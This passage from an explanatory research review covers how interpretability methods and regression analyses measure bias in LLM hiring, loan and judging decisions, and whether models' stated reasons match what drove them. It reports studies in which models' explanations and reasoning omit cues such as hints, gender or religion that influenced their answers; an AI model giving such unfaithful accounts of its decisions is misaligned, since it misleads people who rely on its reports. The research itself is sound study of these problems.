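The methods so far mostly compare a model's inputs with its answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculation that connects them, and change it partway through. This could help when the text alone doesn't show why a detail affected the answer. For example, a college on a résumé might influence a model through its prestige or through what it suggests about the applicant's race.

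### Activations, probes and steering

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces 4,096 activations per token in each of its 32 layers. Researchers often look for a direction, a fixed combination of activations that rises and falls with some trait. To find one for race, they can run many prompts with names typical of Black people and many with names typical of White people, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other.

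Suppose there were only two numbers per token, and the averages were (4, 5) for the Black names and (1, 1) for the White names. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection measures how far an activation lies along this direction. For a new résumé with the activation (3, 4),

projection = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0

The two averages have projections of 6.4 and 1.4, so this résumé is closer to the Black names. A probe is a formula that reads a trait from activations in this way. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation means removing the direction or a component of the calculation, usually by setting its value to zero.

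A successful probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information. A probe could probably detect the race that a name suggests even in a model whose loan decisions ignore race, because the model still has to process the name. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence of what affects the decision, because the researcher sets the value and observes the result. If adding a direction changes the decision, the later layers can respond to that direction. If removing a direction removes the effect of a cue, the cue's effect depended on that direction when the model ran unaltered.

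### Hiring gaps that emerged with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured a bias in hiring decisions and then tried to remove it from inside the model. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fair hiring.

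With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by at most about two percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates. The models also favoured women, generally by less.

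Saturation hid part of the effect under the simple prompt. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates with that prompt and 40% with the realistic one, so the rates had more room to differ under the realistic prompt. In log-odds, the gap rose from roughly 0.18 to 0.46, a smaller increase than the rise from 2 to 11 percentage points suggests. But a log-odds gap of 0.46 would have produced a gap of about 5 points under the simple prompt, so the realistic details also increased the influence of race itself.

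The gap depended on combinations of details that an employer could hardly anticipate. It disappeared when the commercial models wrote a short justification before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps reached 12 points across the main experiments, and 15 with particular combinations of model, context and anti-bias instruction. An employer who tested an instruction on a simple prompt could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

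Karvonen and Marks deleted the description's praise of diversity, which came from Meta's careers page and might have explained the direction of the gap. The gap stayed about the same size.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

The editing method moves each activation to the midpoint between the two groups. For an activation v, a direction u and a midpoint m,

edited v = v − (projection of v − m) × u

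In the example with two numbers, the midpoint between 6.4 and 1.4 is 3.9. The activation (3, 4) becomes (2.34, 3.12), whose projection is 3.9. Two résumés that differed only along this direction would now have identical activations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and layer. When calculating the directions, they also scaled each number by its usual spread.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, typically to under 1 point and always to below 2.5, even though the directions came from Tamkin and colleagues' short yes/no scenarios and the edit was tested on résumés. It also worked when the prompt included a description of General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective.

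In a further experiment, the researchers added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and have broadly similar academic standing. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, a bias that deleting names would not have prevented. The race edit greatly reduced this gap too.

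This is good evidence that the colleges influenced the decision partly through something they share with the names. The shared factor is probably race, but it could include social class, which models also infer from names.

The edit doesn't explain why realistic details enlarge the gap. Moving all candidates to the midpoint is similar to deleting their names, which would also remove the difference between otherwise identical résumés. The company description might increase the difference between the groups along the race direction, or it might make later layers respond more to the same difference. Comparing the projections under the simple and realistic prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

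### What happens inside an unfair judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to model judges. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made favourable and unfavourable versions of each answer for seven kinds of cue. Four kinds add a short note and leave the answer unchanged. The other three insert citation marks or alter the length or tone. Without a cue, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average score of 5.84 out of 10. The table shows how some of the cues changed that average.

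| Subject of the cue | Unfavourable version | Change | Favourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | Few reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 | Most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 |
| Author | "a known extremist" | −0.94 | "an LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 |
| Sources | Claims marked as lacking citations | −0.79 | Citations added | +0.02 |
| Revision | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 | Carefully revised | +0.77 |
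| Tone | Emotional | −0.07 | Scholarly | +0.17 |

All seven judges in the study lowered their scores in response to the unfavourable cues, by 0.36 points on average in GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 in Qwen3-14B.

To check that the cues didn't change the quality of the answers, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare the original and altered versions for six of the seven kinds of cue. The students rated them as practically equivalent, which shows that the rewriting did little damage. Their ratings are weaker evidence that the judges were wrong to use the notes, because the students saw both versions together and could tell that the answers were the same. A person who saw only one version might also lower the score after reading that most reviewers disliked the answer.

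Xu and colleagues then recorded the activations of three open judge models at the last token before the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the original answers formed a tight cluster, and most of those for the altered answers lay far from it. The researchers interpret this separation as bias, but it may mostly reflect the presence of a cue, because favourable and unfavourable versions both moved away from the cluster and an answer's position was unrelated to its score.

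Their analysis of individual cues is more informative. For each cue, they selected pairs in which the score had changed by at least two points and subtracted the original activation from the altered one. Although the activations have 4,096 dimensions, five directions accounted for 84% to 89% of the variation in these differences for each cue they examined. The differences for separate cues became easier to tell apart in later layers, so the judges don't represent every cue as the same general sign of low quality.

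### Steering a judge's score

To test whether these directions affect the score, Xu and colleagues added them to the activations of original answers. The table gives the resulting shift in Llama-3.1-8B's scores, in points. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
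|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Sources | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The random directions had the same strength but much less effect, so the shifts aren't just damage from a large disturbance. Directions for other cues had about 40% to 45% of the effect, which suggests that the cues' influence on the score is partly shared and partly specific to each cue.

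Steering shifted the scores about twice as far as the cue itself because the researchers used the strongest push that still left the judge's output usable. The result shows that the direction can change scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the cue's ordinary effect passes through that direction. The strongest pushes were also mostly at the last layer, where the judge's score is nearly determined. Steering there could produce a low score directly, without recreating what normally causes the judge to give one.

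Subtracting the direction from altered answers moved the scores 52% to 62% of the way back to the original distribution, or 45% to 54% for answers that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction. Asking a model to rewrite the text neutrally moved them back only 9% to 15% of the way, though if the cue is a separate note, deleting it would restore the original text exactly. The researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction to bring the scores back, so part of the recovery could be a general increase in scores that offsets the cue's influence without removing it. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, not that it is the only way the cue affects the judge's score.

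A simple probe on the activations also predicted whether a judge would lower its score by at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training data. (The AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. Detecting whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue was much easier, with an AUC of 0.97. This difference is a good reason not to treat a detected cue as a biased score.

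### Biases that appear only in the activations

A model might represent groups differently without treating them differently. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in three small open models. They used 100 work questions from each of 20 occupations and added a short description of the user, such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They found an expertise direction by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners. A user's expertise score is the projection of the model's activations onto this direction.

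The behavioural measure was the reading level of the model's answer. Steering toward expertise raised it and steering away lowered it. The expertise score was also generally higher for users with relevant occupations, and higher for adults than for children, so the direction seems to capture something close to perceived competence.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that socioeconomic bias appeared in the models' behaviour, while race and gender bias appeared only in their activations. Users who described themselves as high-income generally received answers with a higher reading level than low-income users did. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender, but expertise scores did change. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones. Stating the user's occupation usually reduced such differences.

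The income result shows that a representation and a behaviour can differ by group without one explaining the other. Gemma-2-9B's expertise scores were high for low-income users. If the expertise direction caused the income gap in reading level, the model should have given low-income users the more complex answers.

The evidence for hidden race and gender bias is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Fuentes and Mueller note beside the main results that they found no significant differences between gender and race groups. In a hiring test with 111 résumés, they also found no significant differences by race or gender in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, the four groups' average expertise scores were all between 67.0 and 67.3. Yet they write in the main text that the internal signals differed between groups in this task.

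The hiring task shows why changing a model's decision by steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the steered direction. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But the expertise direction did not explain which candidates the model chose without steering, since those it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

A hidden difference could still matter if another prompt made the model act on it, as the company descriptions might have done in the earlier hiring experiment. Karvonen and Marks looked for signs that could warn of this. When more race- and gender-related features were involved in a model's apparently fair decisions, the model tended to show larger gaps later. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because they had few models and many possible ways to run the analysis. Attempts to predict which anti-bias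 instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Recognising a trait without relying on it

If bias came directly from recognising someone's race or gender, removing the bias would require removing that ability. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B. In one task, the model matched names with a race or gender, and there was a correct answer. In another, it assigned a race or gender to occupations such as engineer or janitor. They measured bias by how far these assignments departed from an even split between the groups.

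The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used gradients to select the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the name task, then set those features to zero.

Removing the race features reduced racial stereotyping of occupations by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by only 2.1%. Removing the gender features reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% without lowering accuracy. The model could still recognise the group after losing part of a stereotype, so a probe's success at detecting race is weak evidence of how much race influences a decision.

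The separation is only partial, since about two-thirds of the racial stereotyping and nearly all of the gender stereotyping remained. Surprisingly, removing the features rated most important for the name task barely affected that task. The model may have other ways to recognise names, or the gradient-based estimates of these features' importance may have been too high. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language rather than to explicit mentions of race or gender.

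*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of stereotyping that such experiments can easily confuse. A model might infer that a "nurturing" person is a woman, or it might describe women and men with different words. For each kind, the paper uses integrated gradients to assign credit to the values that feed the model's final calculation of token scores, then sets the values with the most credit to a constant. The second kind, where gender affects the output, is the relevant one for a loan or hiring decision that states the applicant's gender. A model could infer gender from occupation without letting gender affect its decision.

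### Side effects of an edit

An edit that removes a bias may also remove something else that the decision depends on. For example, Karvonen and Marks first tried a simpler edit that set the projections along the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked in two models but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. A damaged model might also treat all groups alike because it no longer distinguishes between any candidates.

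The midpoint edit was much safer, but it still had side effects. The table shows changes in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

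Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under the realistic prompt mainly to correcting bias. This is plausible for Mistral, which could have lost its preference for Black and female candidates. But it can't account for the whole change in Gemma-3 12B. Even if that model had a race gap of 11 points, raising White candidates to the level of Black ones would increase the average by only 5.5 points. Closing a smaller gender gap would add less. The edit must therefore also have made the model more lenient in general.

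This doesn't invalidate the result on bias. Raising the interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0% would by itself shrink a gap by only about a tenth, so saturation can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared. But because of saturation, the change in an individual candidate's result doesn't cleanly measure how much race contributed. A useful further test would check whether experience and skills change the log-odds by the same amount before and after the edit.

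Side effects can also make a bias appear to grow. When Shan and Mueller removed the features that most influenced the education levels the model assigned to occupations, its measured education bias rose by 75.5%. The model had begun to answer "Bachelor's degree" for nearly everything. The features probably carried information about the occupations, and without it the model gave its default answer. The increase therefore doesn't show that the features had been suppressing a bias.

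The choice of features mattered greatly. Selecting the education features by correlation instead of influence reduced the same bias by about 31%. For race, removing only the features that both methods selected could raise the bias by more than 95%. Even the successful race edit, which reduced bias by 34.2% overall, increased stereotyping for janitors and carpenters while reducing it for engineers and sheriffs.

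## Can a model say what moved its decision?

Inferring what influenced a model's decision takes many prompts or access to its activations. Asking the model takes much less work, but its answer may be wrong, so researchers need something to check it against. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences (what people report wanting) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply), and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. To compare the two for a single decision, a researcher can fit an equation to many of a model's choices, use it to infer what drove a new one, and compare the result with the reason the model gives.

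### Inferring what drove a choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with four attributes each. In one theme, the options were drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other themes were public policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. Every problem appeared with the attributes in two orders, and each option was listed as A once in each order, so position could not favour either. The model replied with its choice and the single most important attribute for that choice, such as "A. Safety."

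The researchers tested four small models, each with and without reasoning. For every combination of model, setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression, like those on randomised résumés, to 4,800 choices from 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (coefficient × attribute difference)

Low, medium and high count as −1, 0 and 1, so the difference between A and B runs from −2 to +2. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its coefficient times this difference. The revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most toward the option the equation predicts.

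Here is one choice with invented coefficients and a constant of zero:

| Attribute | Coefficient | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | High | Medium | +1 | +1.2 |
| Safety | 1.1 | Medium | Low | +1 | +1.1 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | Low | High | −2 | −1.0 |
| Durability | 0.4 | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.3, which gives drug A a probability of 0.79. The revealed driver is efficacy, so the answer "A. Safety." would count as a mismatch. But the two largest contributions differ by only 0.1, and the coefficients are estimates averaged over hundreds of problems. A slightly different sample of choices could have made safety the largest contribution, so the mismatch would not show that the model's answer was false. If drug A had high safety instead, safety would contribute 2.2, and "A. Efficacy." would be a poor account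 of the choice even though efficacy still has the largest coefficient.

### How often the stated reason matched

On new problems, the equation predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Giving every attribute the same weight predicted only 69.2%, so the models had fairly consistent priorities. The attribute that a model named matched the revealed driver 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. Reasoning raised the rate in all three themes for three of the models. The rate fell in all three for Ministral-3-14B, but its two settings were separately trained versions of the model.

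The 61.0% match rate probably understates how well the models report their reasons. When the equation predicts B but the model chose A, the revealed driver is a reason to choose B, so the model is unlikely to name it. If the models always named an attribute on which their chosen option was better, every match would come from the 80.4% of choices that the equation predicted correctly, and the match rate among those choices would be about 76%.

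Much of the remaining disagreement comes from cases where the top two attributes contributed similar amounts. Freedman and Toni repeated the comparison using the driver of the option that the model chose. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two contributions, the stated attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gap.

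The equation could be wrong too, so the researchers checked it by deleting attributes from the prompt. In three combinations of model and theme, they found 314 cases where the stated attribute and the driver differed. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and deleting the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options, instead of deleting it, gave similar figures of 59.6% and 30.6%. This is good evidence that, in these cases, the equation was better than the model's statement at identifying which attribute affected the choice. It is less clear how much the stated attribute mattered, because the models' choices also varied across attribute orders and repeated runs of the same problem.

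The researchers also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, without making a choice. They gave each score a plus sign if the attribute favoured A and a minus sign if it favoured B. The sum of the scores agreed with the equation's predicted choice 76.7% of the time, and the attribute with the largest score was the revealed driver 61.3% of the time. The scores were more repeatable than the one-line answers but no more accurate about the driver. In three of the eight model settings, almost nine in ten attributes on which the options were tied still got a score above 0, so those scores partly measured how important an attribute is in general rather than what decided the case.

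### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

A model might name plausible attributes without knowing anything about its own decisions. As a control, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with "packaging symmetry" or "label border thickness". The models named these in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and according to the equation, they were the driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. The models were therefore not naming attributes at random. But common sense is enough to rule out attributes like a label's border, so this control can't show whether the models knew what drove their decisions.

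Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, addressed this by giving models preferences that common sense would not predict. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights on five attributes. One might prefer a flat with low ceilings, for example. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. When the models then reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, their reports correlated with the weights inferred from their new choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models correlated at 0.10 and −0.01.

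Training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. It also made reports more accurate for preferences the researchers had not instilled. So models can report something about their priorities that common sense alone would not reveal. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine their own workings, because learning to make the choices may also have taught them to describe the preferences.

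### Cues that explanations leave out

Freedman and Toni's models had to pick their reason from a list of four attributes. A free-text explanation can also leave out a cause. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to recommend one of five hotels with randomised attributes and give a reason. The importance of attributes in the stated reasons correlated with their measured effects (rank correlation 0.59 to 0.85). But the models did not mention the hotel's position in the list, although being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average. They also cited the brand too often, given that belonging to a chain changed a hotel's chance of being recommended by only 1.8 percentage points.

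In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them. In another task, the models chose between two people in an ambiguous situation with weak evidence about each. Some explanations used this evidence to justify a choice that social bias had influenced.

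*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar, simple example. GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The older candidate's log-odds of being chosen rose from −1.05 to +0.85, so gender contributed about 0.95 in the woman's favour in each case, and everything else contributed about −0.10 for the older candidate. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

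A model's explanation can also omit a cue that made its answer more cautious. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two volunteers was incompetent, a rich man or a low-income man. It almost always answered that it could not tell because their actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The information about wealth therefore helped produce the cautious answer, perhaps because of safety training, but GPT-4o's explanations did not mention it.

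In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for causes that models omit from their explanations. A language model proposed details that might influence a decision and, for each detail, wrote versions of each case that differed in it. The researchers flagged a detail if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, loan and admission decisions by seven models, they found such effects for gender and race, and in some models for English proficiency or formal writing.

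Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The shift in approvals is good evidence that religion influenced some decisions. The 12.4% is harder to interpret because some decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases leaving out religion would not make the explanation false.

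Incomplete explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had other models predict how 18 models would answer related cases. Seeing the 18 models' explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight ahead and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers of victims were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the victims' genders.

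### What reasoning models add

Reasoning models give researchers much more text in which an influence might appear. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

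These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3% for the professor's opinion instead of 53.9%. A model might mention the professor and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A phrase search would count this as acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint would not. The wording of the hints may matter too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test but 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used less explicit hints.

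People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they may have left out the hint to keep the answer short. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

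Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily reduce the number of biases it leaves unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both models' loan decisions.

Asking for reasons first can also change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models answered questions about affordable housing. Giving a reason before the choice changed 20.6% of Qwen's choices and 35.3% of Gemma's, compared with 3.6% and 1.4% when the reason came afterwards. Reasons given first may not explain the decisions a model makes when it answers directly.

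### Stated reasons as dials

*LAMP* (Local Attribution Mapping Probe; Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's stated reasons as coordinates, without assuming that they are the true causes of its decision. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.80 probability of being positive and lists its reasons with importance weights, such as 0.6 for the acting and 0.3 for the plot. LAMP changes the weights slightly at random, for example to 0.63 and 0.28, and sends them back to the model with the same review and reasons. The model then reports a new probability. After many repetitions, LAMP fits a linear equation that predicts the reported probability from the weights.

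With five reasons per text, the equation explained 16% to 42% of the variance in the probabilities, depending on the model and dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest fit partly to saturation, since probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed with the weights.

They also tested the equation on new wording. A model rewrote each text to emphasise some reasons more and others less, then the tested model reported a new probability and new weights. Using these weights, the equation predicted the new probability with a typical error of 7 to 28 percentage points, which was better than always predicting 50%. This supports the claim that a model's reported weights and probabilities vary together fairly regularly.

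LAMP does not show that the stated reasons caused the original decision, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that it does. Telling a model to give the acting more weight could change its answer even if the acting had no influence the first time. The rewriting test has a similar limitation because both the weights and the probability come from the model's own report. LAMP also can't reveal a cue the model doesn't list. If a loan model responds to the applicant's religion but lists only income and debt, religion is not one of the coordinates, and the equation may still fit well.

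## When can contributions be compared across models, tasks and settings?

The size of a contribution has a unit, whether it comes from a regression, a Shapley calculation or a model's own account of its reasons. Researchers use at least seven units, and each depends on something besides the influence being measured.

| Unit | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Change in ln(p / (1 − p)) | How sharply the model responds to everything; the sampling temperature |
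| Probability points | Change in how often an answer occurs | How close the probability already was to 0 or 1 |
| Flip rate | Share of decisions that change | How many cases were close; random variation |
| Rating points | Change on a scoring scale | How the model uses the scale, and where the scale ends |
| Standardised effect | Change divided by a standard deviation | Which scores the standard deviation comes from |
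| Share of absolute credit | Size of some credits divided by the size of all credits | How the researcher divided the prompt into players |
| Share of variance | Variance due to one source divided by the total | Which cases and other sources the study varied |

### Four cases, three rankings

Suppose that a cue makes a model readier to approve four loan applications, with made-up probabilities of "yes":

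| Application | Without the cue | With the cue | Log-odds | Percentage points | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.50 | +12 | From a tie to "yes" |
| B | 0.98 | 0.988 | +0.50 | +0.8 | Still "yes" |
| C | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.75 | +5 | Still "yes" |
| D | 0.48 | 0.52 | +0.16 | +4 | From "no" to "yes" |

The cue affects C most in log-odds and A most in percentage points. If the bank always takes the more likely answer, the cue changes only D from a refusal to an approval, although it affects D least in log-odds.

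*Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies what leads models to take unsanctioned actions, argues for measuring effects with odds ratios. Rises from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, so they count as equally large. This measure makes sense for comparing how strongly a factor influences a model. But in a thousand runs, the four rises would add 10, 50, 170 and 20 unsanctioned actions, and the number added matters more to someone who has to deal with the consequences.

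Counting only a model's most likely answer can also make a small preference look large. Havinga asked decision models who had written a child's phrase that contained no hint of gender. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named a girl or a boy. In the yes/no decisions about people, by contrast, the advantage for women was small in every unit of measurement, at most 1.5 percentage points in average probability.

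### Flip rates and close cases

The same push flips more decisions when more of them are close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked this out for models that had become slightly different through compression. For small changes,

share of decisions flipped ≈ (density of close cases × average shift) / 2

The density is the share of cases per unit of log-odds near an even choice. The formula divides by two because only a shift toward the other answer can flip a decision. With an average shift of 0.3, about 3% of decisions flip if the density is 0.20, and fewer than 1% flip if it is 0.05.

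Felicio also tested which measures of change predict flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 models. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, was close to the flip rate everywhere (a median ratio of 1.05). The ratio of flip rate to Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, varied fourfold across models and texts. A lower KL divergence in one report than in another therefore doesn't reliably mean that fewer decisions changed.

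More flipped decisions don't necessarily mean more harm. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) changed protected attributes in two standard datasets, Adult (income) and COMPAS (criminal risk). This flipped 8.0% of decisions in Adult and 2.7% in COMPAS. But the share of people who would have got the better outcome if not for their protected attributes was 0.90% in Adult and 2.65% in COMPAS. How close a person was to the decision threshold predicted flips well (AUC 0.883), but it doesn't show whether a protected attribute had brought them close to it.

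Counting changed decisions separately by direction helps when comparing models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests model judges that look for bias in passages, comparing each judge's decision on a noisy text with its own decision on the clean one. It counts changes from "neutral" to "biased" separately from changes the other way, because a single rate of changed decisions would not distinguish a judge that mostly invents bias from one that mostly overlooks it.

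Scores that combine how often a model commits to an answer with the direction of its answers have a similar problem. One widely used bias score is multiplied by the model's error rate on ambiguous questions about two people, where "unknown" is the correct answer. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this score can be near zero just because the model usually abstains. Havinga's results show that the two parts can move in opposite directions. IBM's granite-switch named a person in 347 ambiguous questions about gender, and 76% of these answers followed the stereotype. Keeping only its confident answers left 212 and raised the stereotyped share to 85%, even though the number of stereotyped answers fell by about a third, from roughly 264 to 180.

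### Rating points and standard deviations

A rating point may not mean the same thing in two settings, even for one model. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested judges on texts in many languages and found that texts in languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. For reward models, which are trained to score responses, the share of responses above a fixed score differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Comparing two responses in the same language can't reveal this difference, because both get the extra points. In those comparisons, the judges seemed to work equally well across languages, with accuracies often above 90% to 95%.

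Researchers often compare effects measured on different scales by dividing each by a standard deviation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models judge identical applications under different names. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, or 0.04 standard deviations, but their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rank was 0.049. These two effects are directly comparable because they use the same standard deviation, but the data don't establish which is larger.

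Standardised effects from different studies often aren't comparable, because their standard deviations measure different kinds of variation. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) uses the spread of scores from one model, in one scenario and one language. This spread is mostly the model's random variation, whereas a hiring study might use the spread across candidates. If a cue lowers a score by 0.13 points, the standardised effect is 0.1 when the standard deviation across candidates is 1.3, but 2.6 when it is calculated from repeated scores for the same candidate with a standard deviation of 0.05. A very consistent model can therefore show a large standardised effect even when the change in score is too small to matter in practice.

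### Saturation

A model can be so close to certain of an answer that a push in either direction hardly changes the probability. Huang modelled this for the flip pairs of the crossed battery, in which two questions pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. The stance θ comes from the model's numerical ratings of the two courses of action and runs from −1 to +1. The susceptibility m is how far the answer format shifts the stance. The decisiveness s is the width of the transition from one answer to the other, so a *smaller* s means a more decisive model.

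With m = s = 0.2 and a stance of 0, the two probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27, a gap of 0.46. At a stance of 0.8, they are σ(5) = 0.99 and σ(3) = 0.95, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. The table also includes a more hesitant model with the same susceptibility.

| Model | Gap at θ = 0 | Gap at θ = 0.8 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive (m = 0.2, s = 0.2) | 0.46 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
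| Hesitant (m = 0.2, s = 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The two models have the same m, but the decisive one looks almost four times as biased as the hesitant one on a test of hard dilemmas, while the hesitant one looks more than twice as biased as the decisive one on a test of easy dilemmas.

In log-odds, the gap is 2m/s for every stance, so this unit removes the effect of the starting point. But researchers who have to sample answers can't measure log-odds well on settled cases. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, for example, eight samples of each question will more often than not all give the same answer.

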